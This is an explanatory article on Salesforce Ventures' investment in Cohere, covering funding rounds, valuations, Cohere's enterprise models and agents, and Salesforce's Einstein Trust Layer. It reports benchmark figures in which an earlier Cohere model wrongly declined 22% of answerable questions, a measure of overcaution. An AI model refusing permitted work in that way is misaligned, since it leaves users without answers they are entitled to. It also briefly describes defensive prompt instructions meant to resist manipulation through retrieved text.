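# Salesforce Ventures' investment in Cohere and enterprise-focused language models

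## How Salesforce Ventures came to own part of Cohere

Salesforce Ventures is the investment arm of Salesforce, an American company that sells businesses software for tracking their customers and sales. Since 2023 it has owned part of Cohere, a Toronto company that develops large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict language, which allows it to generate text. Cohere makes enterprise language models, which it designs, prices and deploys for use inside organisations rather than as a consumer product. Its customers are businesses and governments, many of which want to run the models on infrastructure they control.

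Neither company has published how much Salesforce Ventures paid or what percentage of Cohere it holds. The public record consists of funding announcements, press reports of Cohere's valuation at each one, and two posts by Salesforce Ventures explaining why it invested. From these, one can date the stake fairly well and calculate how the value of a stake of any given size would have changed.

### The two companies and the terms of the trade

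Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez had been a research intern at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI labs, and co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design that today's language models are built on. Frosst had been AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's first employee at Google Brain's Toronto lab, and Zhang had worked with Gomez in an independent research group called FOR.ai. According to Salesforce's *Welcome, Cohere!* (2023), the transformer was still not widely used outside Google two years after its invention, and the founders set out to bring "Google-quality AI to the masses."

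Salesforce set up Salesforce Ventures in 2009 as a corporate venture arm, a unit that buys minority stakes in start-ups on behalf of its parent company. Such units seek a financial return, but they usually also seek some benefit for the parent. Salesforce's stated aim was to back companies that could extend its platform. In 2018, before it met Cohere, Salesforce Ventures launched a $100 million fund for Canadian start-ups.

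Start-ups like Cohere raise money in funding rounds, usually named Series A, Series B and so on. In each round, the company issues new shares and sells them to investors at one agreed price, which implies a value for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value before the investment, and the post-money valuation includes the new cash. An investor's percentage is the amount it invests divided by the post-money valuation, so $10 million invested in a company worth $100 million post-money buys 10%.

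Later rounds shrink that percentage because the company issues more shares to other investors, which is called dilution. If a holder buys nothing in a round, its new percentage is its old one multiplied by the pre-money valuation divided by the post-money valuation. At the round's price, the holder's stake is still worth the same amount, because the new investors' cash raises the company's value enough to offset the smaller percentage exactly.

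### One investment in 2023, or two

In March 2023 Salesforce Ventures announced a $250 million fund for generative AI, with "responsible" development as a stated aim. BetaKit's *Cohere among first investments from Salesforce's new $250 million AI fund* listed the fund's first four investments: Cohere, the model developer Anthropic, the search company You.com and a start-up called Hearth.AI. Cohere was the only Canadian company of the four. When the investment was announced, Gomez said Cohere would work with Salesforce to bring its technology to Salesforce's business customers.

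Three months later, on 8 June 2023, Salesforce Ventures published a post welcoming Cohere to its portfolio, and Cohere closed its $270 million Series C round, led by the Montreal venture firm Inovia Capital. The other investors, according to BetaKit's *Cohere announces $270-million USD Series C from Inovia, Nvidia, Oracle, Salesforce*, were the chipmaker Nvidia, the software company Oracle, Salesforce Ventures, DTCP, Mirae Asset, Schroders Capital, SentinelOne, Thomvest Ventures and Index Ventures. The round was "all-primary", meaning that all the money went to Cohere for new shares. Press reports valued the company at more than $2 billion. Earlier in the year Reuters had reported talks at more than $6 billion, so the Series C investors invested at about a third of the valuation discussed that winter.

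Salesforce Ventures most likely invested in Cohere once, committing money in March to the Series C round that closed in June. The March announcement describes money going to four companies, including Cohere, which would make the Series C a second investment. But in June, Salesforce Ventures announced "our investment in Cohere", described it as one of the first few from the March fund, and mentioned no earlier investment. BetaKit's list of Series C investors identifies Index Ventures, but not Salesforce Ventures, as an existing shareholder. Cohere was also already raising money in March, in what BetaKit called its current funding round, of unknown size.

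The available records do not settle the matter, though. BetaKit reported Cohere's total funding as $170 million in March and $445 million in June, an increase $5 million larger than the Series C. A small separate investment could explain the difference, as could rounding. The distinction matters little in practice, because the money came from the same fund either way, the two dates are only about three months apart, and the only known price from 2023 is from the Series C.

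### The reasons Salesforce Ventures gave

The June 2023 post sets out Salesforce Ventures' investment thesis for AI. The firm wanted to invest at every level of the industry, from models, through the tools for training and running them, to finished applications. It expected "significant value" to build up at the model level and thought very few companies could compete there.

Salesforce Ventures' reasons for choosing Cohere in particular were mostly about its ability to sell to businesses. The investors wrote that founders at this level tend to come from research and often know little about running a business, and they were surprised at how well Cohere's team could already talk to customers in their own terms. They liked that Cohere had stayed independent of any single cloud company and could install its models in a customer's own cloud account or on its premises. They also approved of its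 decision not to pursue artificial general intelligence or the largest possible model, which they connected with lower spending on training. Finally, they cited Cohere's results on HELM, a set of benchmark tests that Stanford University runs, where it was "leading the pack in accuracy and fairness" as of June 2023.

Salesforce Ventures' argument had changed by the time it published *Strengthening Our Commitment to Cohere* on 15 August 2025. The post contains no benchmark results and focuses on control for banks, hospitals, telecoms companies and governments that cannot send their data to an outside cloud. Cohere will install its software on these customers' own machines, even on networks with no outside connection. Salesforce Ventures now described Cohere as having moved away from direct competition with general-purpose AI providers and into a category of its own, with two applications: Compass,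 for searching company documents, and North, for agents (systems in which a language model carries out a task over several steps by using software tools).

Salesforce Ventures was still enthusiastic about Cohere in 2025, but much of its reasoning had changed. In 2023 it presented Cohere as one of a handful of leading model developers that happened to specialise in business customers. By 2025, that specialism was its whole case for investing. The change closely follows Cohere's own account, as one would expect from a shareholder writing publicly the day after a funding announcement. Both posts are promotional, so they are good evidence of what Salesforce Ventures wanted to be seen to value but weaker evidence of why it invested. Curiously, the 2025 post's list of Cohere's corporate partners omits Salesforce but includes Oracle and SAP, which both compete with it.

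### The rounds of 2024 and 2025

Cohere's next round came in mid-2024. Reuters first reported it in June as a $450 million raise, with Salesforce Ventures among the returning investors. The final sum was $500 million, which is also the figure in the funding history at Komo, a secondary source. The press reported a valuation of about $5.5 billion after the round.

In August 2025 Cohere raised another $500 million at a $6.8 billion valuation, in a round led by Inovia and Toronto-based Radical Ventures. *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation*, an announcement carried by the Canadian public-sector pension manager PSP Investments, lists Salesforce Ventures among the existing investors who took part, along with Nvidia, PSP and the chipmaker AMD's venture arm. This is the clearest evidence that Salesforce Ventures added to its stake after 2023. In its own post that week, the firm celebrated the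 round but did not say it had invested.

Six weeks later, the Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus Capital Management committed another $100 million to the round, which brought Cohere's valuation to about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Some later accounts therefore describe a single $600 million round at $7 billion. By April 2026, Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion in total, according to PitchBook data cited in Hemmadi's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push* (2026).

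### The merger with Aleph Alpha

On 24 April 2026 Cohere announced a plan to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Both sell sovereign AI, meaning AI whose data, computing and legal control stay within a chosen country or organisation. Aleph Alpha had stopped competing in general-purpose foundation models in mid-2024 and turned to software that clients use to build chatbots and other applications. It brought contacts in German government and industry, and a wealthy shareholder, the retail conglomerate Schwarz Group. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), an announcement by the group's technology division, Schwarz Digits, says the group intends to lead Cohere's next funding round with €500 million (about $600 million) of "structured financing".

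The companies call the deal a merger, but a person familiar with it told BetaKit in April that Cohere, much the larger of the two, was buying Aleph Alpha. How much the deal dilutes existing Cohere shareholders depends on how many new shares go to Aleph Alpha's owners. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that those owners would get 10% of the combined company and Cohere's shareholders 90%. The combined company keeps Cohere's name. The Financial Times reported that it was valued at around $20 billion, which would make the 90% stake worth about $18 billion, more than two and a half times the value of all of Cohere seven months earlier.

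The merger announced in April was only a plan until Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a binding agreement on 16 September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). It still needed regulatory approval, and *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reported that completion was expected later in the year. On 29 October, Cohere was "in the final steps" of the acquisition, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026). No report of a completed merger had appeared by early December.

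### The Series E and its two valuations

On the same day, 29 October 2026, Cohere (2026) announced the "initial close" of its Series E. A round can close in stages, with the investors who are ready signing first and others joining on the same terms over the following weeks or months. Cohere's target for the full round is C$7 billion.

Bloomberg reported Cohere's valuation as US$20.5 billion, while Cohere gave C$35.7 billion. The figures are in different currencies, and Bloomberg's is the pre-money valuation, while Cohere's is post-money and includes C$7 billion of new money. The Canadian government is putting in up to C$1.6 billion, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, gives the same commitment as US$1.14 billion, which implies a rate of about C$1.40 to the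 US dollar. At this rate, US$20.5 billion is C$28.8 billion, and adding the new money gives C$35.8 billion, which matches Cohere's figure to within rounding.

Cohere's figure also depends on the company filling the whole round. Cohere declined to disclose how much investors had committed, though its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". Schwarz's $600 million and Canada's $1.14 billion come to about a third of the US$5 billion target. Canada will pay in stages while it checks Cohere's progress on jobs and investment. The pre-money figure is therefore safer for valuing an older shareholding.

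Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* and Dina list the same participants: Schwarz Group, the Government of Canada, Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital, Inovia, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures. Salesforce Ventures is not among them, but its absence does not show that it sold its shares or decided against buying more.

Even if Salesforce Ventures sat out the round, it would keep the shares it already owned. It would have to sell those separately, and nobody has reported a sale. Its absence from the October 2026 lists of investors also doesn't prove that it sat out. Such lists are often partial, and the Canadian government introduced its own shorter one with the word "including". In September 2025, Bloomberg named Nvidia and the PSP pension fund as returning investors in that year's round but left out Salesforce Ventures, whose participation Cohere had announced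 the month before. Radical Ventures, which co-led the 2025 round, is also missing from the October 2026 lists. The round remains open to further investors.

### What a stake might be worth

To see how these events affect a holding from 2023, suppose that Salesforce Ventures put $10 million into the Series C at a post-money valuation of $2.2 billion. The $10 million is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate. The table tracks this purchase and leaves out any later ones.

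| Event | New cash | Valuation used | Holding afterwards | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series C, June 2023 | $270 million | $2.2 billion post-money | 0.45% | $10 million |
| 2024 round | $500 million | $5.5 billion post-money | 0.41% | $23 million |
| August 2025 round | $500 million | $6.8 billion post-money | 0.38% | $26 million |
| September 2025 extension | $100 million | $7.0 billion post-money | 0.38% | $26 million |
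| Aleph Alpha merger | none | $20.5 billion, before Series E | 0.34% | $70 million |
| Series E, if Cohere fills it | $5 billion | $25.5 billion post-money | 0.27% | $70 million |

Each step multiplies the previous holding by the share of the company that existing owners keep. In 2024, for instance, they kept $5.0 billion of $5.5 billion, or 91%, and in the merger they keep 90%. Three years of dilution before the Series E reduce the percentage by about a quarter, while the value of the holding grows sevenfold. Nearly two-thirds of that $70 million comes from the increase between September 2025 and October 2026. The final value is proportional to the purchase, so a $30 million purchase would have become about $210 million.

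The example leaves out dilution from share options, which Cohere presumably gives its staff, as other start-ups do. It also treats all shares as equal. In venture deals, the newest shares often carry preference rights, such as a claim to be repaid first if the company is sold for a disappointing price. A headline valuation applies the price of those shares to all the older ones that lack such rights. Schwarz's "structured financing" may well include terms of this sort, which would make the 2023 shares worth less than the table shows. The example further assumes that the $20.5 billion covers both Cohere and Aleph Alpha and that the merger completes on the reported terms. The $70 million is a value on paper, because Cohere's shares do not trade on a stock exchange.

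Even a stake several times the size of the example holding would be a minor asset for Salesforce. The example holding would equal less than 3% of the $2.7 billion of gains Salesforce reported on its investments in the quarter to July 2026. Most of the investment gains it has reported came from Anthropic, which got its first Salesforce money from the same fund in the same week as Cohere. Salesforce has not published a comparable figure for Cohere.

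The Series E could in principle have affected Salesforce's reported results for the following quarter. American accounting rules allow a company to carry a private shareholding at cost and adjust it when similar shares sell at a different price. The first close came on 29 October, two days before Salesforce's quarter ended. On the example's numbers, the adjustment would be about $43 million. Salesforce's net income for those three months was $2.03 billion, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), so the gain would be about 2% of net income, small enough to go unnoticed in a total.

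## How Cohere builds and sells models for businesses

In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written submission to American legislators, Cohere named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as its competitors and distinguished itself by its data security and its independence from the technology giants. Cohere's models are technically similar to its competitors', since all are transformers. They are enterprise products mainly because Cohere trains them for tasks such as answering questions from a company's own documents and operating that company's software, and because they fit on a few chips that the customer controls.

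### From a question to a cited answer

If a bank employee asks an internal assistant how much adoption leave she can take, a language model alone cannot answer, because its training data did not include the bank's policies. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to base its answer on.

Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks. Software splits the bank's documents into short passages, and an embedding model (Cohere's is called Embed) turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector *q*, and the system picks out the passages whose vectors *d* have the highest cosine similarity to it:

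cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. A passage headed "Welcoming a new family member" can therefore score well even if it never uses the word "adopt".

This search can go wrong in several ways. Splitting documents into passages may separate a rule from its condition, so that the system finds "six months' leave" but misses "after one year of service" in the next passage. The leave policies for Canada and Germany, or for 2023 and 2026, may have nearly identical vectors, so the search may return the wrong one. The search must also respect access rights, or any employee could find out a colleague's salary. If the search misses the right passage, later steps cannot recover it.

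The first search is fast because the passage vectors already exist, but the embedding model never processes the question and a passage together. A reranker does, scoring each candidate against the question and putting the most relevant first. Each score takes a full run of a neural network, so the system reranks perhaps a hundred candidates rather than a million, and keeps the best few. Cohere sells its reranker separately and advertises the latest version, Rerank 5, as giving sharper search with fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate). A shorter, better list gives the more expensive language model less text to process. Reranking does not fix outdated documents, because an old leave policy can be just as relevant to the question as the current one.

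Finally, one of Cohere's Command models reads the question and the remaining passages and writes the answer. The model card from Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, describes an optional setting in which the model marks phrases with the numbers of the results that support them. The employee can then check the six months against the policy. But the model also generates these citations, and it can misread a passage or cite one that does not support the claim.

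A model may also answer when it should decline. Cohere tested this with questions about workplace policies and technical manuals, and reported the results in *Command A* (2025). The Command A model correctly treated 96% of the answerable questions as answerable and recognised 91% of those that the documents could not answer. Its predecessor, Command R+ Refresh, recognised 95% of the unanswerable questions but wrongly declined to answer 22% of the answerable ones.

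### Six specialists averaged into one model

Command A has 111 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cohere first trained it to predict text and then to follow instructions. After that it made six copies and trained each to specialise: in code, safety, RAG, mathematics, multilingual work or long documents. It then merged the six into one model by taking a weighted average of their parameters:

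θ_merged = *w*₁θ₁ + *w*₂θ₂ + … + *w*₆θ₆, where *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₆ = 1

Each θ is one specialist's full set of parameters, and merging averages each parameter separately across the specialists. If a parameter is 0.30 in the code specialist and 0.10 in the other five, equal weights give about 0.13. Customers benefit because the merged model takes up only as much memory as one specialist. The method also let separate teams at Cohere work in parallel.

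Cohere's researchers chose the weights for averaging its specialist models by trial and error. When the merged model did badly in a subject, they raised the weight of that subject's specialist. This necessarily lowered the other weights, and the researchers found the resulting drops in performance hard to predict. Averaging took little computing, but testing every candidate across hundreds of measures was slow.

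Merging the specialist models works only if they stay fairly similar. All six started from the same instruction-following model, and each team mixed in some training data from the other subjects. Keeping the specialists consistent mattered more than making each as good as possible. The merged model scored 1.8% below the specialists on average, with the largest losses in code.

Cohere went through this cycle twice. In the second, it trained the specialists by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly. A final stage, called "polishing", repaired damage from the merging and improved the writing. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the best one for further training. Several rounds of preference training followed. On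 general tasks, human raters preferred the model's answers to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 43% of comparisons before polishing and 50% afterwards. On code, the share rose from 30% to 47%.

### How Command A compared in early 2025

Those percentages come from Cohere's main human evaluation, which used about 800 prompts, mostly written from scratch by its own annotators. Raters saw two answers in random order without knowing which model wrote each. They chose the better one or called a tie, which counted as half a win. About 65 raters took part in each full comparison. The table gives Command A's win rate against four opponents, where 50% means the two models did equally well.

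| Type of prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 68.8% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 47.2% |
| Reasoning | 71.7% | 49.3% | 51.4% | 30.7% |
| Code | 63.4% | 54.7% | 46.8% | 38.3% |

Command A was roughly level with GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, and clearly behind GPT-4.5 on reasoning and code. Its biggest lead came on 22 business tasks that Cohere put together, such as summarising meetings and extracting information. Its pass rate on these was 94.2%, against 84.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 79.1% for GPT-4o. But Cohere's older Command R+ Refresh also beat both rivals on these tasks, with 87.4%, although it was much weaker on most other tests, so the tasks probably suited the way Cohere trains its models.

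Command A scored 4.73 out of 5 on answering questions from company documents, a task central to Cohere's pitch, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.72. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software faults, Command A scored 26.8% and DeepSeek V3 scored 42.0%, though Cohere had not trained Command A for that kind of work. The competing models are all now several generations old.

### Command A+ and the two-GPU requirement

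Command A+ followed on 20 May 2026. According to Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026), it accepts images as well as text and covers 48 languages, up from 23. It is also open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters. Cohere had published Command A's parameters too, but only for non-commercial use. The new model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and was a first for the company, according to VentureBeat.

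Cohere advertises that Command A+ can run on two Nvidia H100s. These are GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and each holds 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The number needed depends mostly on how many parameters a model has and how precisely the computer stores them:

memory in GB ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Command A+ has 218 billion parameters. The table compares the result with the minimum hardware that Cohere Labs lists.

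| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | H100s that this would fill | Listed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 436 GB | 5.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 218 GB | 2.7 | 4 |
| 4 | 109 GB | 1.4 | 2 |

The two-GPU claim therefore holds only at 4 bits. Storing parameters with fewer bits means rounding them, which can make a model worse. Cohere limited the damage by rounding only some layers and then training the rounded model to match the original's output, and it reports negligible differences in quality. The model needs a little more than 109 GB of memory because the other layers keep their full precision. The rest of the two chips' 160 GB has to hold the text of every conversation in progress, so a service with many simultaneous users would need more chips.

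Command A+ uses only 25 billion of its parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through 8 of 128 blocks called experts, plus one that all tokens share. These experts are parts of one network, unlike the specialists that Cohere merged into Command A. The design reduces computation but not memory use, because the router may send the next token to any of the experts.

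### Where the model runs and who can see the data

Customers of Cohere's online service send their text to machines that Cohere runs. In a private deployment, the model runs in the customer's own cloud account or data centre, so the customer need not send data to Cohere.

In a cloud account, the cloud company still owns the machines. A court could order it to hand over the data, and the customer has to trust its security. A customer that installs the model in its own data centre no longer has to trust a cloud company, only its own administrators and any contractors it lets in. The strictest arrangement is an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. Nobody can read the data remotely, but Cohere's engineers also cannot log in to fix a fault.

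Gomez told an audience at Davos that Cohere cannot see the data flowing through its models or shut the models off, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*. His description fits private deployments but cannot be true of the online service, where Cohere's machines have to process the text.

This privacy makes the models more expensive and less convenient for customers to run. They have to buy or rent GPUs, which cost the same whether busy or idle, and employ people to run them. They cannot add capacity on a busy day as easily as users of a shared service can. New versions arrive later, especially on air-gapped networks, where someone has to bring them in physically. Because Cohere cannot see what the model is doing, the customer has to catch errors and misuse itself.

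### North, the agent platform

Employees set up agents in North by describing a task in words. Typical tasks are writing reports and summarising documents, according to BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North*. North became generally available in August 2025 after seven months of early access. *Cohere launches North for secure AI agent deployment* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that it runs on customers' premises, including on air-gapped networks, and keeps audit trails of what it generates. Constellation Research's *Cohere North generally available* lists the bank RBC, the computer maker Dell and the Korean IT company LG CNS among the early users.

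An agent works in a loop. The model writes a short plan and then a structured request, such as one to look up an order in a database. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model makes another request or finishes. A mistake at any step can spoil the task, so reliability matters as much as peak ability. *Command A* reports that, on a simulated retail help desk, the model completed 60% of tasks on a single attempt but had only a 40% chance of completing the same task on all four of four attempts. GPT-4o did about the same.

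Command A+ is a large improvement by Cohere's own measurements. It scored 85% on a simulated telecoms help desk, compared with 37% for Command A Reasoning, a 2025 sibling of Command A. North's score for using information from earlier sessions rose from 39% to 54%.

In October 2026 Cohere released North 2, which it advertises as having more than 15 new features. It also promotes CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, as a customer that used North "to transform its customer support in 90 days". Cohere's account is decent evidence that CoreWeave put North to real use, but weak evidence of how much North helped, because Cohere sells North and chose which customer to feature.

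### Standing against other models in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, gave Command A+ a score of 37 on its Intelligence Index at release, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, and just above Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Super (Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026)). Cohere's announcement described the score as "outperforming other leading open models". That could be true only of models closer in size to Command A+, because three weeks earlier Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. It put the best closed model, GPT-5.5, at 60.

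Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so newer scores are not comparable with the earlier 37. By late November, Command A+ scored 6, and the median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters was 23 (Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*). Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1, which shared the lead in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 50, apparently on the same revised scale (Artificial Analysis). Command A+ is therefore far behind the best models, open or closed, but it is fast, taking 3.5 minutes per task against a median of 13.5 for comparable models.

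Its best result in May was on a test of factual knowledge, where it ranked first for not making things up. It answered about 9% of questions correctly and 13% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 78%. This profile suits RAG, where the facts come from the documents and the main danger is the model confidently making something up.

### Revenue and customers

Press reports put Cohere's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, at $35 million in March 2024 and $240 million in 2025. Dina reported that, according to Cohere, ARR grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026 and the number of customers rose twentyfold to 300. Its customers include Bell Canada, Fujitsu, TD Bank and PwC.

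Cohere gave the growth rate but not the amount, which can be roughly estimated. If the $240 million describes the end of 2025, ARR was probably lower in September 2025. Growth of 165% would then put it below about $640 million in September 2026. The $20.5 billion valuation in the October funding round would be more than 30 times that ARR.

The customer figure is harder to interpret. It implies only about 15 customers a year earlier. If the revenue and customer figures covered the same business, average revenue per customer would have fallen by almost 90%. More likely, Cohere is counting only certain customers, perhaps those who use North.

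Cohere has not published its profit or loss, what it spends on computing, or how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the growth is profitable.

### Stronger and free alternatives

The main objection to Cohere's business is that customers can get privacy with better models elsewhere. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through their business clouds, and Google offers Gemini for customers' own data centres, including air-gapped ones. A company with capable engineers can also download a Chinese open-weight model and run it for the cost of the hardware.

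Cohere responds mainly by emphasizing control. In an essay for Fortune (2026), Gomez argued that countries should be able to rely on diverse providers, and that Cohere's customers can "take full custody of" its models. The same month, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst said technology that one country can switch off is "not a foundation you can build on", and the company reported a "huge number" of enquiries (BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*).

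This answers the first half of the objection well. A bank that uses Claude through its own cloud account may control its data, but it cannot keep the model running if the supplier has to withdraw it.

The argument is much weaker against open-weight models, because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has already downloaded. Cohere's models do have the advantage of being smaller than the largest of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 753 billion parameters for GLM-5.2 and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Even at 4 bits, GLM-5.2 would need five H100s and Kimi K3 would need 18 just to hold the weights. But small models have improved quickly. Simon Willison (2026) noted in *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"* that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the August version of the index. Its 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on a single H100 without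 any rounding.

Command A+ is free to download, so Cohere has to earn its money from North, its search products, managed hosting and support. That may well work, since many banks and ministries would rather pay a supplier they can hold to a contract than maintain a free model themselves. Some will refuse Chinese models on security grounds, but they could still choose an American open-weight model such as Nemotron 3 Super. Cohere's position is strongest with buyers who want to depend on neither the United States nor China. Fortune (2026) counts only Cohere and the French company Mistral as prominent developers of large models outside those two countries.

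## Where Cohere fits among the models Salesforce offers

As of September 2026, Salesforce offers ready-to-use language models from five developers in its software, but none from Cohere. In 2023 both companies had suggested that Cohere's models would be included. That could have made it easier for Cohere to reach business customers, since many companies already keep their sales and support records in Salesforce's software. Customers can still connect a Cohere model themselves, and Cohere has an app in Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns.

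### Why Salesforce offers many models

At a launch event in June 2023, Salesforce's chief engineering officer, Srini Tallapragada, told customers, "We don't want to pick models for you", according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce launches AI Cloud, aims to be abstraction layer*. He expected businesses to choose a model for each task, partly on cost. A small, cheap model can summarise a support call, while an agent that plans ten steps may need the most capable model.

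Models also go out of date quickly. The *Supported Models* page of Salesforce's developer documentation lists 13 retired models whose requests now go automatically to a successor. For instance, a request for GPT-4 goes to GPT-4o. This keeps customers' applications running, though Salesforce advises customers to test each application with the replacement model.

Salesforce also has a commercial reason to offer models from several developers. If customers can switch models without leaving its software, Salesforce keeps those customers, and the developers have to compete for a place in the software.

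### A prompt's route through the Einstein Trust Layer

Customers can switch models easily because all the models sit behind the same software, the Einstein Trust Layer. It sits between customer data and the language models, where it masks data, routes requests and keeps records. *Follow the Prompt Journey*, a unit of a Salesforce training course, explains it with a fictional credit-card company. A customer, Dennis Maxfield, writes in a chat that he cannot upgrade his card and asks whether he needs a minimum credit score. Jessica, who works in customer service, gets a suggested reply through the following steps. The later steps come from the next unit, *Follow the Response Journey*.

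1. The software takes a template for support chats and fills its blanks with Maxfield's name, company, address and years as a customer. It uses only records that Jessica has permission to see.
2. A search finds a help article on credit-card requirements and adds the relevant passage, as in any RAG system.
3. Pattern matching and machine learning pick out personal details, and the software replaces each with a label. Maxfield becomes NAME_1, and the model can still write a sensible sentence around the label.
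4. The software adds defensive instructions, for example that the model must not answer questions it has no data on. These make it harder for someone to manipulate the model through the text it reads.
5. A gateway sends the prompt to the chosen model, which in this example belongs to OpenAI. OpenAI would normally keep prompts for a time to check for abuse. Its agreement with Salesforce forbids it to retain any, so Salesforce does the checking.
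6. Machine-learning models score the reply for toxic language, such as hate or profanity, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most toxic. The application receives the score along with the reply.
7. The software puts the real names back, and Jessica can send the reply, edit it or ignore it.
8. An audit trail keeps the prompt, the original reply, the toxicity scores and Jessica's feedback, all with timestamps.

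According to Salesforce's course, masking is disabled for agents, so an agent may send a customer's real name to the model. The safeguard is then the no-retention agreement, or running the model on systems that Salesforce controls. When masking is on, every model is limited to 65,536 tokens per request, counting both prompt and answer, while Cohere's Command R could take 128,000. A company that wants to analyse a very long contract may therefore have to turn masking off.

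Masking can also remove too much. In the course's example, the software replaces "Cumulus credit card" with a label, although it is a product name and not a card number. The model then lacks the name of the card Maxfield wants to upgrade.

The no-retention agreement is a contractual promise, and OpenAI's machines still have to process the text. A reply with a low toxicity score can still be false. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* documentation recommends that people check most replies before sending them and holds customers "ultimately responsible" for what they send.

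### Four routes for a model

Salesforce-managed models are ready to use and do not require an account with the developer. Some run on systems that Salesforce controls, which it calls its trust boundary, and its partners run others. Customers can also bring their own LLM (BYOLLM) by connecting a model through their own account with a provider, or use the Open Connector for models that the other options do not cover.

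| Route | Who runs the model | Whose account | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed, inside the trust boundary | Salesforce, on Amazon Bedrock | Salesforce's | Anthropic's Claude, Amazon's Nova |
| Managed, run by a partner | Mainly OpenAI, Microsoft and Google | Salesforce's | OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini |
| BYOLLM | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI or Google | The customer's | Those that Salesforce supports from each provider |
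| Open Connector | The customer, or a host it chooses | The customer's | Any with a compatible interface |

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that runs models from several developers. Salesforce also offers beta access to two of Nvidia's Nemotron models on Bedrock, but does not mark them as inside its trust boundary.

BYOLLM suits a company that already has a contract with a model provider such as Google. The company's requests still pass through the Trust Layer, and Salesforce counts 30% less usage for them. The provider's data retention rules presumably depend on what the company negotiated in that contract.

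After launching BYOLLM earlier in 2024, Salesforce launched the Open Connector to let customers and partners connect any language model (Salesforce, *Build Generative AI Solutions with LLM Open Connector*, 2024). The model must accept requests in a set format that Salesforce based closely on OpenAI's. Salesforce gives IBM's Granite and Databricks' DBRX as examples of models customers might connect.

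### What Salesforce announced and what it lists

On 12 June 2023, four days after Cohere closed its Series C, Salesforce (2023) announced AI Cloud, a bundle of generative AI products that included the Trust Layer. AI Cloud was "designed to host" models from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere and others entirely within Salesforce's infrastructure. That wording did not commit Salesforce to offering the models, and the announcement gave availability dates for the Trust Layer and eight other products but not for any outside developer's model. Still, a customer reading it could reasonably have expected Cohere's models to become available.

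Cohere's models are missing from the managed models that Salesforce listed in September 2026. The list includes eight versions of Claude, two Amazon models and many from OpenAI and Google. Its only embedding models are two entries for OpenAI's Ada 002, although embedding is one of Cohere's specialities.

None of the 13 retired models, which go back to GPT-3.5, are from Cohere either, so Cohere's models have probably never been a standard option for Salesforce's customers. Salesforce may still have used them in ways that neither list would show, such as in a trial with a few customers or in a feature that doesn't name its model.

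Salesforce could have offered Cohere's models through its existing connection to Amazon Bedrock. Amazon's cloud division began offering Command R and Command R+ on Bedrock on 29 April 2024, according to AWS's *Cohere Command R and Command R+ now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). That summer, however, Salesforce supported only three Bedrock models for BYOLLM, all of them versions of Claude 3.

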